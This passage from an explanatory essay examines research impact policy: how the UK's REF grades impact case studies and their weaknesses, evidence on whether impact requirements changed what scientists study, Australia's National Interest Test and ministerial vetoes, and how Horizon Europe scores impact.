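| What the readers found | High-scoring | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to specific groups, with evidence of reach and significance | 84% | 32% |
| A clear link from the research to the claimed impact | 97% | 50% |
| Generally high-quality supporting evidence | 82% | 7% |
| Inappropriate adjectives | 20% | 38% |

The weak cases tended to describe activities, such as having "disseminated" the research or held an event, but not what anybody had done differently afterwards. Among cases that claimed a policy change, 11 of 26 high-scoring ones also described what happened when the policy came into force, compared with 5 of 29 low-scoring ones.

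Some low-scoring authors also claimed far too much. One reported "economic impact on a worldwide scale", worth billions of pounds, based on an unpublished report by the research team that didn't disclose its method. Another took credit for a large company's product because it resembled the researchers' prototype. The low scores are some evidence that panels can recognise inflated claims when authors have to support them.

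The differences in language were smaller. High-scoring cases were slightly easier to read, averaging 30.9 on a 100-point readability scale against 27.5 for low-scoring cases, both typical of writing for graduates. They also spelled out cause and effect more often, with words such as "because". The researchers concluded that unwritten rules about style may have contributed to the grades.

Reichard has since played this down in *Rhetoric over substance?* (2024), which checked the summaries of 76 cases for 47 features of evaluative language and found a measurable difference in only five. Reichard argues that poor presentation may have kept some deserving cases from a better grade, but that good presentation probably didn't raise the grades of undeserving ones.

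That seems broadly right, though counting the features that don't differ is a weak test, because the few that do could still have swayed panels. The large gaps in content may also be unreliable. The coding sheet asked readers what might account for a case's high or low score, so they probably knew the score, which could have influenced how they judged the evidence. Reichard and colleagues also left out cases graded 3*, so they were comparing the best with the worst. To separate writing from substance, someone would have to give panels two versions of the same case, one written well and one badly.

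Watermeyer and Hedgecoe, who observed a mock panel at Cardiff University, were more worried about presentation. Academics on the panel graded the university's draft cases before the real submission, and the cases that "best sold impact" received the highest scores, as Reichard and colleagues report. But these reviewers were guessing what the official panels would want, in an exercise nobody had run before, so the study shows more about how universities prepared than about how the REF graded cases.

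Gemma Derrick studied the official panels through interviews and observation, and argued in *The Evaluators' Eye* (2018) that scores depended heavily on who the evaluators were and how they worked as a group. Few had judged impact before, and many relied on familiar signs of scientific excellence. Derrick compared some of their shortcuts to groupthink. Separate interviews by Watermeyer and Chubb included one panellist's description of impact as "so many words of persuasive narrative" and an admission that panels could overlook less tangible evidence.

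Panels' shared habits do less damage to the ranking of departments than one might expect, because a single panel grades every department in a subject and any excess generosity applies to all of them. A preference for certain kinds of evidence is more serious because it favours departments whose benefits are easy to document. For example, a change in a clinical guideline leaves a public record, but a change in how people think about their local history may leave almost none.

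Universities can respond to that preference before any panel meets. For *Governing by narratives* (2022), Bandola-Gill and Smith studied case studies and REF guidance and talked to people who had helped to produce the cases. Funders had chosen a narrative format partly because it could accommodate complicated and unusual routes to impact. Bandola-Gill and Smith found that it had instead encouraged "restrictive storytelling", in which authors reduced complicated histories to simple accounts of research leading to change. The 2029 rules allow for indirect or serendipitous routes, but authors may still prefer a simple account because they have only 2,200 words and £229,000 is at stake.

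Recent attempts to grade cases with language models raise a similar worry about presentation. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, gave 6,220 cases from REF 2021 to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared its grades with each department's published average because the grades for individual cases were again unavailable. The correlation was positive in all 34 subjects, ranging from 0.18 in economics to 0.56 in psychology, on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement.

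The model did best when it read only the title and summary, without the detailed evidence. This may be because a summary is enough to show what kind of benefit a case claims, and some kinds reliably score well. The model could not check whether the claims were true. Newer models would probably match the panels' scores more closely, but in doing so they would also copy the panels' preferences. For 2029, the REF team will allow AI only in its internal administration and leave judgements of quality to people.

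### How a true account can mislead

Even if every case study were accurate, the collection could easily mislead readers, most obviously because universities submit only their successes. In 2014 they submitted one case for every 7.5 research staff. The bridge engineers and their colleagues may have finished 20 projects over the period or 200, and their three best cases could look the same either way. The panel wouldn't know whether useful research was common in the department or rare and lucky.

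Universities also select case studies by the strength of their evidence. Evaluations cited by King's College London and Digital Science reported that some kinds of impact seemed "too risky" to submit in 2014 because the guidance was ambiguous. Wilkinson's *Evidencing Impact* examines one faculty at the University of the West of England, where 37 of the 68 staff and doctoral students who answered a survey saw a risk of favouring research with the "best" evidence over a representative picture. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, but given the incentives, universities probably do select this way.

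All 18 of the faculty's case studies relied on testimonials. A letter from a road agency is good evidence that the agency used the research but weaker evidence that the research saved £5 million a year, especially if the engineers drafted the letter and the agency hopes to work with them again. Seven cases also used evidence that the researchers had gathered during the research, such as trials and evaluations. That evidence may be stronger than a letter, but the researchers had an interest in finding a benefit.

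Shared credit between universities is another problem. REF rules allow more than one department to claim the same impact if each made a distinct and material contribution. The departments can also use the same description. The King's team found around 100 pairs of very similar documents in the 2014 set, most of them from different subjects at one university or from the same subject at two universities.

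These shared claims can be honest. Suppose the new inspection schedule needed the engineers' work on corrosion, a second university's sensors and a third university's statistical model, and it saved the agency £30 million by July 2028. If any of the three had been missing, there would have been no savings, so each university can truthfully say that its research made £30 million of savings possible. But adding up the three case studies would give £90 million, because the same savings would be counted three times.

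The hardest question is what would have happened without the research. Under the REF 2029 rules, a case is eligible only if its impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the research. This is a sensible test, but a university doesn't have to estimate how much difference the research made. It has to explain how the research contributed and list sources that could corroborate the account.

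Suppose another laboratory was about to publish the same finding on corrosion, and would have persuaded the agency to act two years later than the engineers did. The agency would then have saved £20 million by July 2028 instead of £30 million, so the engineers' contribution was £10 million. A panel could reasonably call that £10 million difference a significant reduction, which makes the case eligible, and then grade the reach and significance of the whole £30 million. The engineers may not know about the other laboratory.

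Some case studies give much better evidence than the rules require. Reichard and colleagues found high-scoring cases that used randomised trials or other comparison groups to show that a new practice worked. A trial can show that an agency's new inspection schedule prevents more failures than the old one, but not whether the agency would have found the new schedule without the engineers' research.

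Harm is almost entirely missing from the case studies. A department doesn't have to mention that its advice led a government into an expensive mistake, and the King's team found the tone of the cases "universally positive". Even a perfect audit of the submitted cases would reveal very little of the damage that research can do, for which Derrick and colleagues coined the word "grimpact".

### What the evidence costs

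Evidence of impact takes time to collect, particularly when the benefit appeared ten years after the research and the people who saw it have changed jobs. *Preparing impact submissions for REF 2014* (Manville and colleagues, 2015), the official evaluation of the first round, estimated that universities spent about £55 million on the impact part, a little over 3% of the funding that depended on it. That is roughly £7,900 per case study, including the accompanying statements of strategy.

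The REF as a whole cost £246 million in 2014 and about £471 million in 2021, according to official reviews. Most of this paid for work on publications, research environments and administration rather than impact. The figures exclude any loss from researchers choosing different topics because of the REF.

For a funder, 3% is a reasonable price for evidence that influences how it spends the rest. Individual universities get less for their money, because if every department hires a writer, their relative positions stay about the same. REF 2029's word limit and simpler template should save some effort, although universities will probably keep using their longer templates for drafting, as Roberts expects.

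The case for the REF is strongest when it is compared with schemes that ask for promises of impact. Nobody knows what became of most of the activities in Pathways to Impact plans. In the REF, a reader can look up a case study about pesticides and find official figures showing a 430% increase in approvals of biological alternatives, or one about broadcasting that cites a peer-reviewed analysis of how the BBC changed its coverage. The UK also published weak case studies along with strong ones, whereas Australia released only a selection of high-scoring ones from its similar exercise. This openness is largely why critics have been able to study the REF's failings so closely.

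REF 2029 may also make the selection problem more manageable. When an outside organisation paid for the research behind a case, the university must now give the funder's name, the grant number and the amount. A research council could then calculate what share of the grants it awarded in 2015, for example, appears in any case study. That share would understate how many grants had an impact, because each department can submit only a few cases, but the calculation would at least include the grants that led nowhere.

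## Did impact requirements change what scientists chose to study?

Impact requirements probably changed what a minority of researchers studied, though nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. Donald Braben feared in 2009 that naming a beneficiary would turn a discovery project into an applied one. That could happen, but researchers can also meet the requirement without changing their research, and much of the evidence doesn't show which they did.

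### Five ways to respond

Suppose a botanist studies mosses that dry out completely and revive when it rains, and the botanist's funder starts to require an impact statement.

| Response | What the botanist does | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Writes the statement and carries on as before | Only the statement |
| Relabelling | Runs the same experiments but calls them work on drought-proof crops | New words in the proposal, the same papers |
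| Added outreach | Takes a tray of dried moss to six schools a year | School visits, the same papers |
| New methods or partners | Asks the same question on damaged bogs, with a charity that restores them | New co-authors and field data |
| New topic | Gives up moss to study how wheat seedlings survive drought | Papers on a different subject |

Research changes only when scientists adopt new methods, new partners or a new topic. The boundary between these is blurry, since switching from moss to wheat is a big change for a moss specialist but a small one for someone interested in drought generally.

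Chubb, Watermeyer and Wakeling's *Fear and loathing in the academy?* quotes very different responses from academics in the 51 interviews also used for Chubb's thesis. A literature professor in Australia insisted that "you cannot stop me thinking about Keats in the morning!" An Australian finance professor enjoyed outreach but saw it as "a service thing", separate from research. A British biology lecturer liked "going into the more practical" work, which might change how people manage things and was closer to the lecturer's original aims as a scientist. This sounds like a change in the lecturer's research, but the change could be in partners or in topic.

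### What researchers reported

In *The politics of research impact*, Chubb and Reed (2018) used the same interviews to examine why academics resisted the policy. Many believed that impact favoured certain types of research and worried that some disciplines would lose funding. Interviewees also described harm to motivation and research quality. Where impact seemed to drive research, some said they would reorient their work, often at the expense of quality.

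This is the most direct testimony that impact rules could change research, but it is mostly about what people said they would do. Some of them may also have planned to change their research for a reward that hardly existed.

Chubb and colleagues report that over two-thirds of their interviewees used words such as "constrict", "limit" or "stifle" when discussing their freedom. But the interviewees were describing other management pressures as well as impact, and researchers can feel constrained without changing what they study.

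Rewards could even discourage some researchers from doing useful work. Fast Track Impact (2018) suggests that people who already cared about public benefit may stop pursuing it when their university tells them it won't submit their work for assessment. Most researchers' work never becomes a case study, so many could have been told this.

The largest survey on the subject is the Real-Time REF Review, which Research England commissioned for the UK funding bodies. *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* (Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) reports on a national survey that received 2,934 responses between October 2020 and January 2021. Researchers rated the REF's effect on several aspects of research from −3 (greatly decreased) to +3 (greatly increased), separately for the research community and for their own work.

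| Average rating of the REF's effect | Research community | Own research |
|---|---|---|
| Public relevance | +0.54 | +0.30 |
| Novelty, such as "blue sky" research | −0.79 | −0.48 |
| Authenticity (the work reflects researchers' own interests) | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Integrity | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Quality | +0.21 | +0.22 |

The authenticity question is the closest measure of whether people still study what they want to. Researchers thought the REF had reduced authenticity three times as much in the community as in their own work. They also thought it had affected novelty and public relevance, but not quality, more in the community than in their own work. On most questions about their own research, they most often answered that the REF had made no difference.

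An average of −0.25 is hard to interpret because it could mean that a quarter of respondents reported a slight loss of authenticity and the rest reported none, or that one in twelve reported a severe loss. An earlier pilot study gives a clearer figure. Of 598 academics at four universities, 15% said they had to change their research focus, according to Times Higher Education's *REF*.

Some of the gap between the ratings may come from bias. People may not notice how much incentives have changed them, or may believe rumours about everyone else. Manville and colleagues found that researchers relied partly on hearsay about earlier exercises. But both sets of answers could also be accurate. If 15% of a department of 30 changed focus (four or five people), the other 25 or so could truthfully say that the REF had changed the department's research but not their own.

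Neither survey isolates the effect of the impact element, because the REF also grades publications and research environments. Focus-group participants in the larger study complained that the REF favoured journal articles over books and discouraged interdisciplinary work, which have little to do with impact. Some blamed the impact element for favouring applied, short-term research. Others said it had helped researchers plan early for societal benefits, for example by involving a wide range of people from outside academia.

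Differences between fields also suggest that impact isn't the whole explanation. Social scientists reported a larger loss of authenticity in their own work (−0.36) than physical scientists, engineers and mathematicians did (−0.15), although theorists in the physical sciences had been among the loudest critics of impact statements. But the latter group includes many engineers, who find impact easier. Manville and colleagues warn that people with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and that their sample under-represented research-intensive universities.

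### Did the publications change?

Publications would be better evidence than opinions, but no study appears to have compared what researchers published before and after a funder introduced an impact statement. The studies of NSF awards counted the benefits applicants promised under the Broader Impacts rule but did not test whether their research topics had changed since 1997.

The closest substitute for direct evidence comes from health research. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) compared projects from 2008–2014 with projects from 2015–2021. They analysed 26,510 projects funded by the EU and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using software to sort the project descriptions into five kinds of research: basic biomedical science, treatments, diagnosis and screening,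 risk factors in populations, and health management and policy.

Projects from the EU's strategic health calls moved markedly towards diagnosis, populations and health systems. By comparison, topics changed less in life-science grants from the European Research Council, which judges proposals only on excellence, and in two kinds of NIH grant in which researchers largely choose their own topics.

The publications from the EU health projects changed less than the project descriptions, and basic biomedical research remained a central part of the published work. Some relabelling would produce this pattern, if applicants described their work as closer to patients while continuing much the same laboratory research. But the same pattern would also appear without any relabelling if projects combined hospital and laboratory teams and the laboratory teams wrote more of the papers.

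This comparison doesn't test an impact criterion directly, because the EU scored impact in both periods. The change probably had more to do with the topics the EU requested in its calls.

A newer project at King's College London will apply text mining to REF data from 2014 and 2021 to study how research achieves impact, according to UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025). Universities had a financial reason to show impact in both rounds, so the data can't show what academics would have studied without that incentive.

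### How much does it cost to redirect a scientist?

NIH sometimes sets aside roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites scientists to apply. The economist Kyle Myers studied these invitations, which put much stronger pressure on scientists than an impact statement does.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, first asked whether these grants changed what the winners published. Winners may have had better ideas than losers or already worked on the topic, so Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had requested. Both effects faded after four to five years.

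Myers then estimated how much money it would take to persuade scientists to change direction, using three pieces of information:

- how much money each call offered
- how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier work
- whether the scientist applied

If scientists routinely pass up well-funded calls slightly outside their field, they must find it hard to change direction. Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common size of change in the data. None of NIH's common grants is that large.

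An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a change of one standard deviation required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a change of that size "a qualitatively small difference". The two versions measure change in different units, so one result can't be used to confirm the other, but both imply that change is expensive.

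Scientists mostly applied for money to do what they were already doing, and familiarity with the topic affected their decisions to apply much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

An impact statement offers much weaker encouragement. In the earlier example of inflated claims, a more persuasive statement added $12,000 to an applicant's expected award. Myers's $4 million may already allow for the chance of losing. If it is instead the full size of the prize, it has to be multiplied by the chance of winning, which ACSH, an American science advocacy group, puts at one in five for such grants. Applying would then be worth $800,000, about 67 times as much as the more persuasive statement.

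That comparison probably understates the effect of impact statements. Scientists can ignore a targeted call, but UK researchers had to include an impact plan nearly every time they applied to a research council. Over 20 applications, the $12,000 becomes $240,000. Myers's estimate also applies to fairly large changes. A scientist who is equally keen on two possible projects gives up very little by choosing the one with clearer uses, so even a small reward could determine which one they pick. Young researchers who haven't specialised yet may often be in that position.

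Other studies of targeted funding mostly find modest or temporary effects. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared UK researchers who won grants on themes chosen by the funder with similar researchers who won grants for their own ideas. The study covered 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience, and identified the topics of their papers from citation patterns. Researchers with thematic grants changed their topics more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

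The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found even less change in research topics in Norway and Switzerland. Its *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants shifted researchers' topics more than open grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less. A funder that reads only the papers it paid for could easily overestimate its influence.

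*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), a Swedish study with possible implications for impact statements, followed researchers who applied to targeted calls and similar researchers who did not. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved about as much as funded ones.

Planning a project and finding partners for it may change what people want to study, whether or not they get the money. If so, a required impact plan could have the same effect, at least on applicants who take it seriously. Alternatively, people who were already moving towards the topic may have been the ones who chose to apply. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to know which explanation is right, and Myers's finding that NIH winners and losers diverged is a reason for doubt.

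### Why cause is hard to establish

In *Governing Science*, Gläser and Laudel reviewed research on how policy shapes the content of science and concluded that little was known. They distinguished researchers who start with a policy and look for its effects from those who start with a piece of research and ask what shaped it, including policy. The first approach makes it easy to credit a policy with changes that would have happened anyway.

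Coburn took the second approach in *Why researchers change direction*, interviewing 21 biomedical scientists. They said changes of direction were common, and almost all of them mentioned luck. Failed experiments and new collaborators also led people to new topics, and several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID. An evaluator who looked only at those researchers' publications could mistake any of these changes for an effect of funding policy.

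Governments also introduced impact rules alongside other reforms. *The Impact of Changing Funding and Authority Relationships on Scientific Innovations* (Whitley, Gläser and Laudel, 2018) describes three decades in which public research funding grew much more slowly, and sometimes shrank. Many countries changed how they allocated and monitored the money, and reformed the institutions that govern research. Madsen and Nielsen note that funders meanwhile reserved more money for themes of political interest.

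In the UK, the research councils phased in impact plans soon after the financial crisis, and by 2013 universities were preparing case studies for the first REF. These overlapping events make it hard to tell why a scientist changed topics. A physicist who moved from string theory to medical imaging in 2012 might have wanted a better impact plan, a grant from a medical programme or a secure job, or might have become interested in imaging after meeting a radiologist.

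### A test using the UK's abolition

Pathways to Impact ended on 1 March 2020, but the REF continued to reward impact, so the change helps separate some of these causes. If the plans had pushed researchers towards applied topics, some should have moved back once the councils stopped requiring the plans.

A fair test needs a comparison group that went through the same pandemic and the same REF but had no change in grant rules. UK researchers funded mainly by charities could be that group, if the charities kept their impact rules the same. An evaluator could match them with council-funded researchers by subject, seniority and earlier topics, much as Madsen and Nielsen did for thematic grants.

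The outcome should come from publications, because applicants might describe identical research differently once the form changed. One option is the share of each researcher's papers that are applied. Evaluators should classify the papers without knowing who funded them, and leave out papers on COVID. The estimate would then be:

effect = (change in applied share, council-funded) − (change in applied share, charity-funded)

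Suppose the applied share falls from 40% to 37% among council-funded researchers and rises from 38% to 39% among the others. The estimated effect is −3 − 1 = −4 percentage points. This would suggest that the plans had raised the applied share by about four points.

The evaluator could also compare the councils. The biology council had scored the plans, NERC had left them out of its rankings, and STFC gave impact more importance after the abolition. If the plans affected what scientists studied, applied research should have declined more in biology than in environmental science, and perhaps not at all in the fields that STFC funds. The evaluator would need to check that trends in applied research didn't already differ between these fields before 2020.

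A clear decline would be good evidence that the plans had affected topics, but finding no decline would be weaker evidence that they hadn't, because applicants still had to discuss impact elsewhere in their proposals. A physicist who had spent years learning medical imaging might also find it hard to switch again, although Madsen and Nielsen's results suggest that many researchers do go back. People who started their careers after 2020 might show the effect more clearly because they had fewer earlier choices to reverse.

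Nobody appears to have published such a test, but one should now be feasible because a three-year project that began in 2020 has had time to produce papers.

### Would a shift be good or bad?

Critics see a turn towards impact as a loss of basic research. Scientific American's *What’s Lost When Research Is Driven Primarily by Funding* argues that metrics for rating universities filter down to individual scientists and limit what they choose to study. *The effects of funding policies on academic research*, a study of UK policy, found that institutions seemed to value impact and income more than academic merit. One academic in Manville and colleagues' focus groups said that constant pressure from the REF left no time for ambitious long-term work.

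There is also a good economic reason to worry. Myers points out that firms do less basic research than society needs because they struggle to capture the full value of their discoveries. If public funders also favour projects whose uses applicants can name in advance, few others will pay for the rest.

Supporters of impact requirements reply that scientists' own choices aren't necessarily best for the public. Scientists compete for priority and prestige, and Myers notes that these rewards may lead them away from what society would prefer. In the interviews by Chubb and colleagues, a British education professor described a colleague who had won an enormous grant and didn't care whether the research had any impact. The professor called this "an appalling waste of tax payer's money". A British archaeologist called planning for outside benefits "a minor tax" on people with the privilege of choosing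 their own work.

The value of a shift in research topics depends on what researchers give up and what they study or produce instead. A biologist may do much more good by leaving a crowded field to work on a neglected disease, but would probably do less by dropping a promising research question to make small improvements to a website for farmers.

Impact statements are a poor way to encourage the first kind of move, because applicants choose which benefit to describe and have good reason to pick one that is easy to explain and document. It is easier to write a statement about a disease with a wealthy charity and an interested drug company than about one whose patients are poor and unorganised. Targeted funding can go wrong too, and Coburn notes that targeting by disease has left some diseases with less research money than others relative to the harm they do.

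A funder that knows which need is neglected can at least name it and help scientists with the cost of switching to it. Few funders have tried this, and Myers was not aware of any grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories.

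## What happened in Australia and the European Union?

Australia asked applicants for a short statement about the national interest, which officials and a minister then read. The statement caused a long political fight. The European Union made impact one of three scored parts of a proposal, and that score has probably decided far more grants than the Australian statement.

### Australia rates its universities once

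The Australian Research Council (ARC) funds university research outside medicine and has graded universities on what their research achieves. The government announced this grading exercise, the Engagement and Impact Assessment, in December 2015. The ARC piloted it in 2017 and ran the first full round in 2018, according to its *Consultation Paper*.

Panels rated each broad field at each university as high, medium or low on three counts. Engagement meant how researchers worked with people outside academia, impact meant what the research had achieved, and approach to impact meant what the university had done to help. The Australian Research Council left out fields with fewer than 150 research outputs (a book counted as five) unless the university volunteered them. It also accepted that some fields might have no impact to report. The Australian Research Council's *Engagement and impact ratings*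 give the national results:

| Rating | Engagement | Impact | Approach to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 215 | 277 | 159 |
| Medium | 317 | 284 | 325 |
| Low | 94 | 76 | 153 |

At least 118 of the fields rated high for impact were not rated high for approach. Either the panels judged approach more harshly, or much of the high-rated impact came about without strong support from the universities. The second explanation would count against the view that research mainly lacks better planning.

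No funding depended on the ratings. Social Science Space's *Assessing Australia's Poor Record of Impact Assessment* (2020) called the exercise unpopular and said people doubted that it could produce meaningful findings. Hardly anyone noticed the results, which came out within days of those from Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), a much larger exercise that graded research quality.

*Trusting Australia's Ability* (Sheil, Dodds and Hutchinson, 2023), an independent review of the ARC, recommended ending both exercises. The reviewers argued that the impact assessment allowed too little time between research and benefit, and that its case studies risked rewarding style. They also thought it encouraged universities to compete in ways that duplicated expertise. The University of Sydney told them that each ERA round took more than 40,000 hours of staff time and over $2 million in salaries.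 The impact assessment was smaller and presumably cost less, but universities said the effort of both exercises outweighed the benefit.

Sheil and colleagues described the feedback as strong support for stopping. Of the 223 submissions, 154 gave an opinion on the question, and 55% of those agreed, or 38% of all submissions. That is respectable support but not a consensus. In August 2023 the government agreed, at least in principle, to all ten of the review's recommendations, according to the Department of Education's *Review of the Australian Research Council Act 2001*.

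Australia therefore gave up looking for impact afterwards, when there is some evidence, and went on asking every applicant about it beforehand.

### The National Interest Test

On 25 October 2018, senators learned at a hearing that the former education minister Simon Birmingham had refused grants that the Australian Research Council (ARC) had recommended. Six days later the government announced a National Interest Test, which replaced a small box for "benefit & impact" on ARC application forms. Applicants had to explain their research's potential for "economic, commercial, environmental, social or cultural benefits to the Australian community", according to the University of Melbourne's *National Interest Test* page.

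That is broad enough to cover nearly anything, and the old box had asked for something similar. The important change was in who used the answer. The ARC's chief executive judged the statement separately from peer review, and had to be satisfied with it before recommending a project. The minister could then consider it when deciding whether to approve the grant. (The Australian academics who told Chubb about embellishing their applications were speaking years earlier, so the test can't be blamed for that.)

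In practice the ARC used the test to get statements revised. Brookes, in *‘Broken and unnecessary’ NIT test slows $257m in research grants*, reported figures that the Senate forced the government to release in September 2022. Across four funding programmes with more than 2,300 applications, the ARC rejected nobody because of the test, but it asked 78% of the 377 successful applicants to rewrite their statements.

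Drawing on the same documents, the Australian Greens' *ARC documents reveal CEO meddling in hundreds of research applications* (2022) counted 322 applications sent back across eight programmes, only 13% of those that had reached the chief executive. Nearly two-thirds of the 322 went back more than once.

The two figures are consistent if the ARC mostly sent back statements from projects that later received funding. Seventy-eight per cent of 377 is about 294. If Brookes's four programmes were among the eight, roughly nine in ten of the statements sent back came from these projects. Reviewers had already judged the science, so the rewriting delayed grants but did little to determine which projects received them.

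The most serious complaint about the editing came from Senator Mehreen Faruqi of the Greens, who said it was hard not to conclude that the ARC had interfered disproportionately with Indigenous researchers. The ARC had sent back 10 of 27 applications (37%) to the Discovery Indigenous scheme, compared with 153 of 1,335 (11%) for early-career awards, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Editing at the ARC*.

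Two months later the ARC's chief executive corrected some evidence to a Senate committee. Zielke (2022), in *Correction to evidence ARC*, said that the scheme had funded ten projects, and that these were the same ten that had needed revision. The 37% is therefore also the scheme's success rate, which was much higher than in the other programmes. A fairer comparison is between funded projects: ten out of ten in the Indigenous scheme against 78% elsewhere. If every funded project had a 78% chance of going back, all ten would do so about 8% of the time:

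0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

Faruqi's suspicion could still be right, but the evidence for it is a lot weaker than a threefold difference suggests.

### From "will" to "could"

The Australian Research Council (ARC) revised its National Interest Test from 1 December 2022, and its *National Interest Test statement* page shows both versions. The limit rose from 150 words to 200. Applicants previously had to explain how their research "will" benefit Australia and what pathway might lead to adoption. They now explain how it "could" benefit Australians and how they might promote the results. They need not give a timeline, and the ARC reminds them that they can write "outcomes might".

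This partly answers the objection that nobody can forecast discovery. A mathematician can honestly say that their work might lead to safer banking, even if they can't promise it. But it is also very easy to claim that something "could" happen, and readers can't judge from that claim alone how likely it is.

The ARC's advice for basic research is a little inconsistent. The ARC says that a statement can't rest mainly on producing knowledge and must describe value beyond academia. But it then suggests training future researchers, guiding later research and international collaboration as benefits, and says that the people a discovery empowers may include "other academics". The ARC probably wanted to give theorists an honest way to meet this requirement, which is sensible, but its advice leads them to describe academic benefits as social ones.

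The revision also moved the editing from the ARC to the universities. A deputy vice-chancellor must now certify that the statement is in plain English and answers the questions, and the ARC then accepts it as final. Reviewers also see it. Universities already had reason to polish the text. Edith Cowan University's *Articulating National Interest in Grant Applications* (2022) told researchers that the university's "Brand and Marketing area" would review their statements. In 2019, Fast Track Impact, which trains researchers, had published a recipe for statements in which the first paragraph lists the project's goals and why they matter, and the second lists the Australians who will benefit and names an organisation for each group if there is room.

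A statement written to that recipe will be clear and fairly specific, but it gives little evidence of whether the named organisation wants the research. An anonymous researcher who runs a social media account about ARC grants told Brookes that the test produced only "150-word blurbs that no one will read". Nobody seems to have studied whether the public, the statements' official audience, reads them.

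### Ministers and the veto

Sheil and colleagues found that at least four ministers had refused recommended grants on at least six occasions since 2001. The reported reason was poor value for money, except for five refusals on security grounds in 2020, and most of the cancelled projects were in the humanities. The reviewers of those projects had already considered value for money and national benefit.

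The acting minister, Stuart Robert, rejected six projects on Christmas Eve 2021, and these refusals did more than any others to bring about reform. Some members of the ARC's College of Experts, who help assess applications, resigned in protest. A Senate inquiry then considered a Greens bill to abolish the veto. Research Professional News' *Senate inquiry says veto should stay* reported that the committee thought a minister who had to "rubber-stamp" grants could not be responsible for them, although it recommended an independent review.

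The committee was right that ministers, unlike reviewers, answer to Parliament for public money. Sheil and colleagues accepted this but proposed that the minister approve only the rules and the total budget, leaving individual grants to an expert board. The minister could still stop a grant on national security grounds but would have to tell Parliament. They noted that, as far as they knew, no health minister had ever vetoed a grant recommended by the medical research council's committee.

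Sheil and colleagues said little about the test itself. They thought a board could judge the national interest better than a minister or a chief executive, and advised the ARC to review the process once it had a board. Parliament amended the ARC's Act in March 2024, and a new board took over that July.

The national interest test remains, and every Australian Research Council (ARC) application needs a statement of up to 200 words, according to the ARC's *Articulating National Interest in Grant Applications*. On 14 May 2026 the minister, Jason Clare, told Parliament about 13 refusals under the security veto, according to the ARC's *Update on Research Security* (2026). The ARC published the scheme each application came from but not the projects or the universities. The announcement also did not reveal whether any of the applications had passed the ARC's own approval process, according to Future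 Campus' *Clare Vetoes 13 ARC Grants*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the refusals were justified.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) plans to replace 15 grant schemes with seven from 2027 if the government agrees, according to its *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (July 2026). The ARC will reconsider the National Interest Test as part of an effort to cut red tape, and may ask people outside academia to advise on societal impact.

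One of the new schemes, Prioritise, brings back ministerial approval. It would make about three grants every two years, worth $4–6 million a year each, for national priorities. Ministerial approval seems more appropriate here than for a historian's fellowship, because the government chooses the priority openly and applicants know who will decide. The ARC estimates that about 80% of the research it funds already supports national priorities, probably because the priorities are very broad.

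### How the European Union scores impact

Outside the European Research Council, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027) scores most proposals from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria: excellence, impact, and the quality and efficiency of implementation. As in Horizon 2020, a proposal needs at least 3 for impact. It normally also needs at least 3 on each of the other two criteria and at least 10 in total. For "innovation actions", which fund work such as prototypes and trials, the Commission multiplies the impact score by 1.5 when ranking proposals.

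In much of the programme, the Commission chooses the intended benefit and applicants must argue that their work would contribute to it, whereas Australian applicants can choose any benefit that sounds good. Suppose the Commission invites proposals for earlier flood warnings in small river valleys, as a step towards fewer deaths from extreme weather. A team that wants to build a forecasting model has to explain how the model would lead to the warnings and how the warnings would lead to fewer deaths. It should also say which water agencies would use the model, how large the effect might be, what could get in the way and what the team would do about it.

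Behind the calls are nine "key impact pathways", under which the Commission tracks what the whole programme achieves:

- Three are scientific: new knowledge, skilled researchers and open science.
- Three are societal: progress on EU policy priorities, progress on the EU's research "missions", and the uptake of research in society.
- Three are economic: growth, jobs and investment.

An article in fteval Journal's *Impact of Research and Innovation Policy at the Crossroads* (2019) presented the nine pathways as a means of "tracking and communicating" impact. They are mainly a reporting tool, and no project has to serve all of them, but they strongly suggest to applicants what the Commission hopes to count.

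The scores can easily reverse the order of proposals. Suppose four teams answer the flood call and there is money for two:

| Team | Excellence | Impact | Implementation | Total | Total without impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | Fails threshold | 10 |
| B | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 13 | 9.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

C and D win, but A and B would have won without the impact score. A scores highest on the other two criteria, and its total of 12.5 is well above the required 10, but it fails because its impact score is below 3. B passes every threshold but loses by half a point.

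Cases like B's matter more than the thresholds. Horizon 2020 could fund only about a quarter of the proposals that reviewers judged good enough, so most of the competition was among proposals that had already passed the thresholds.

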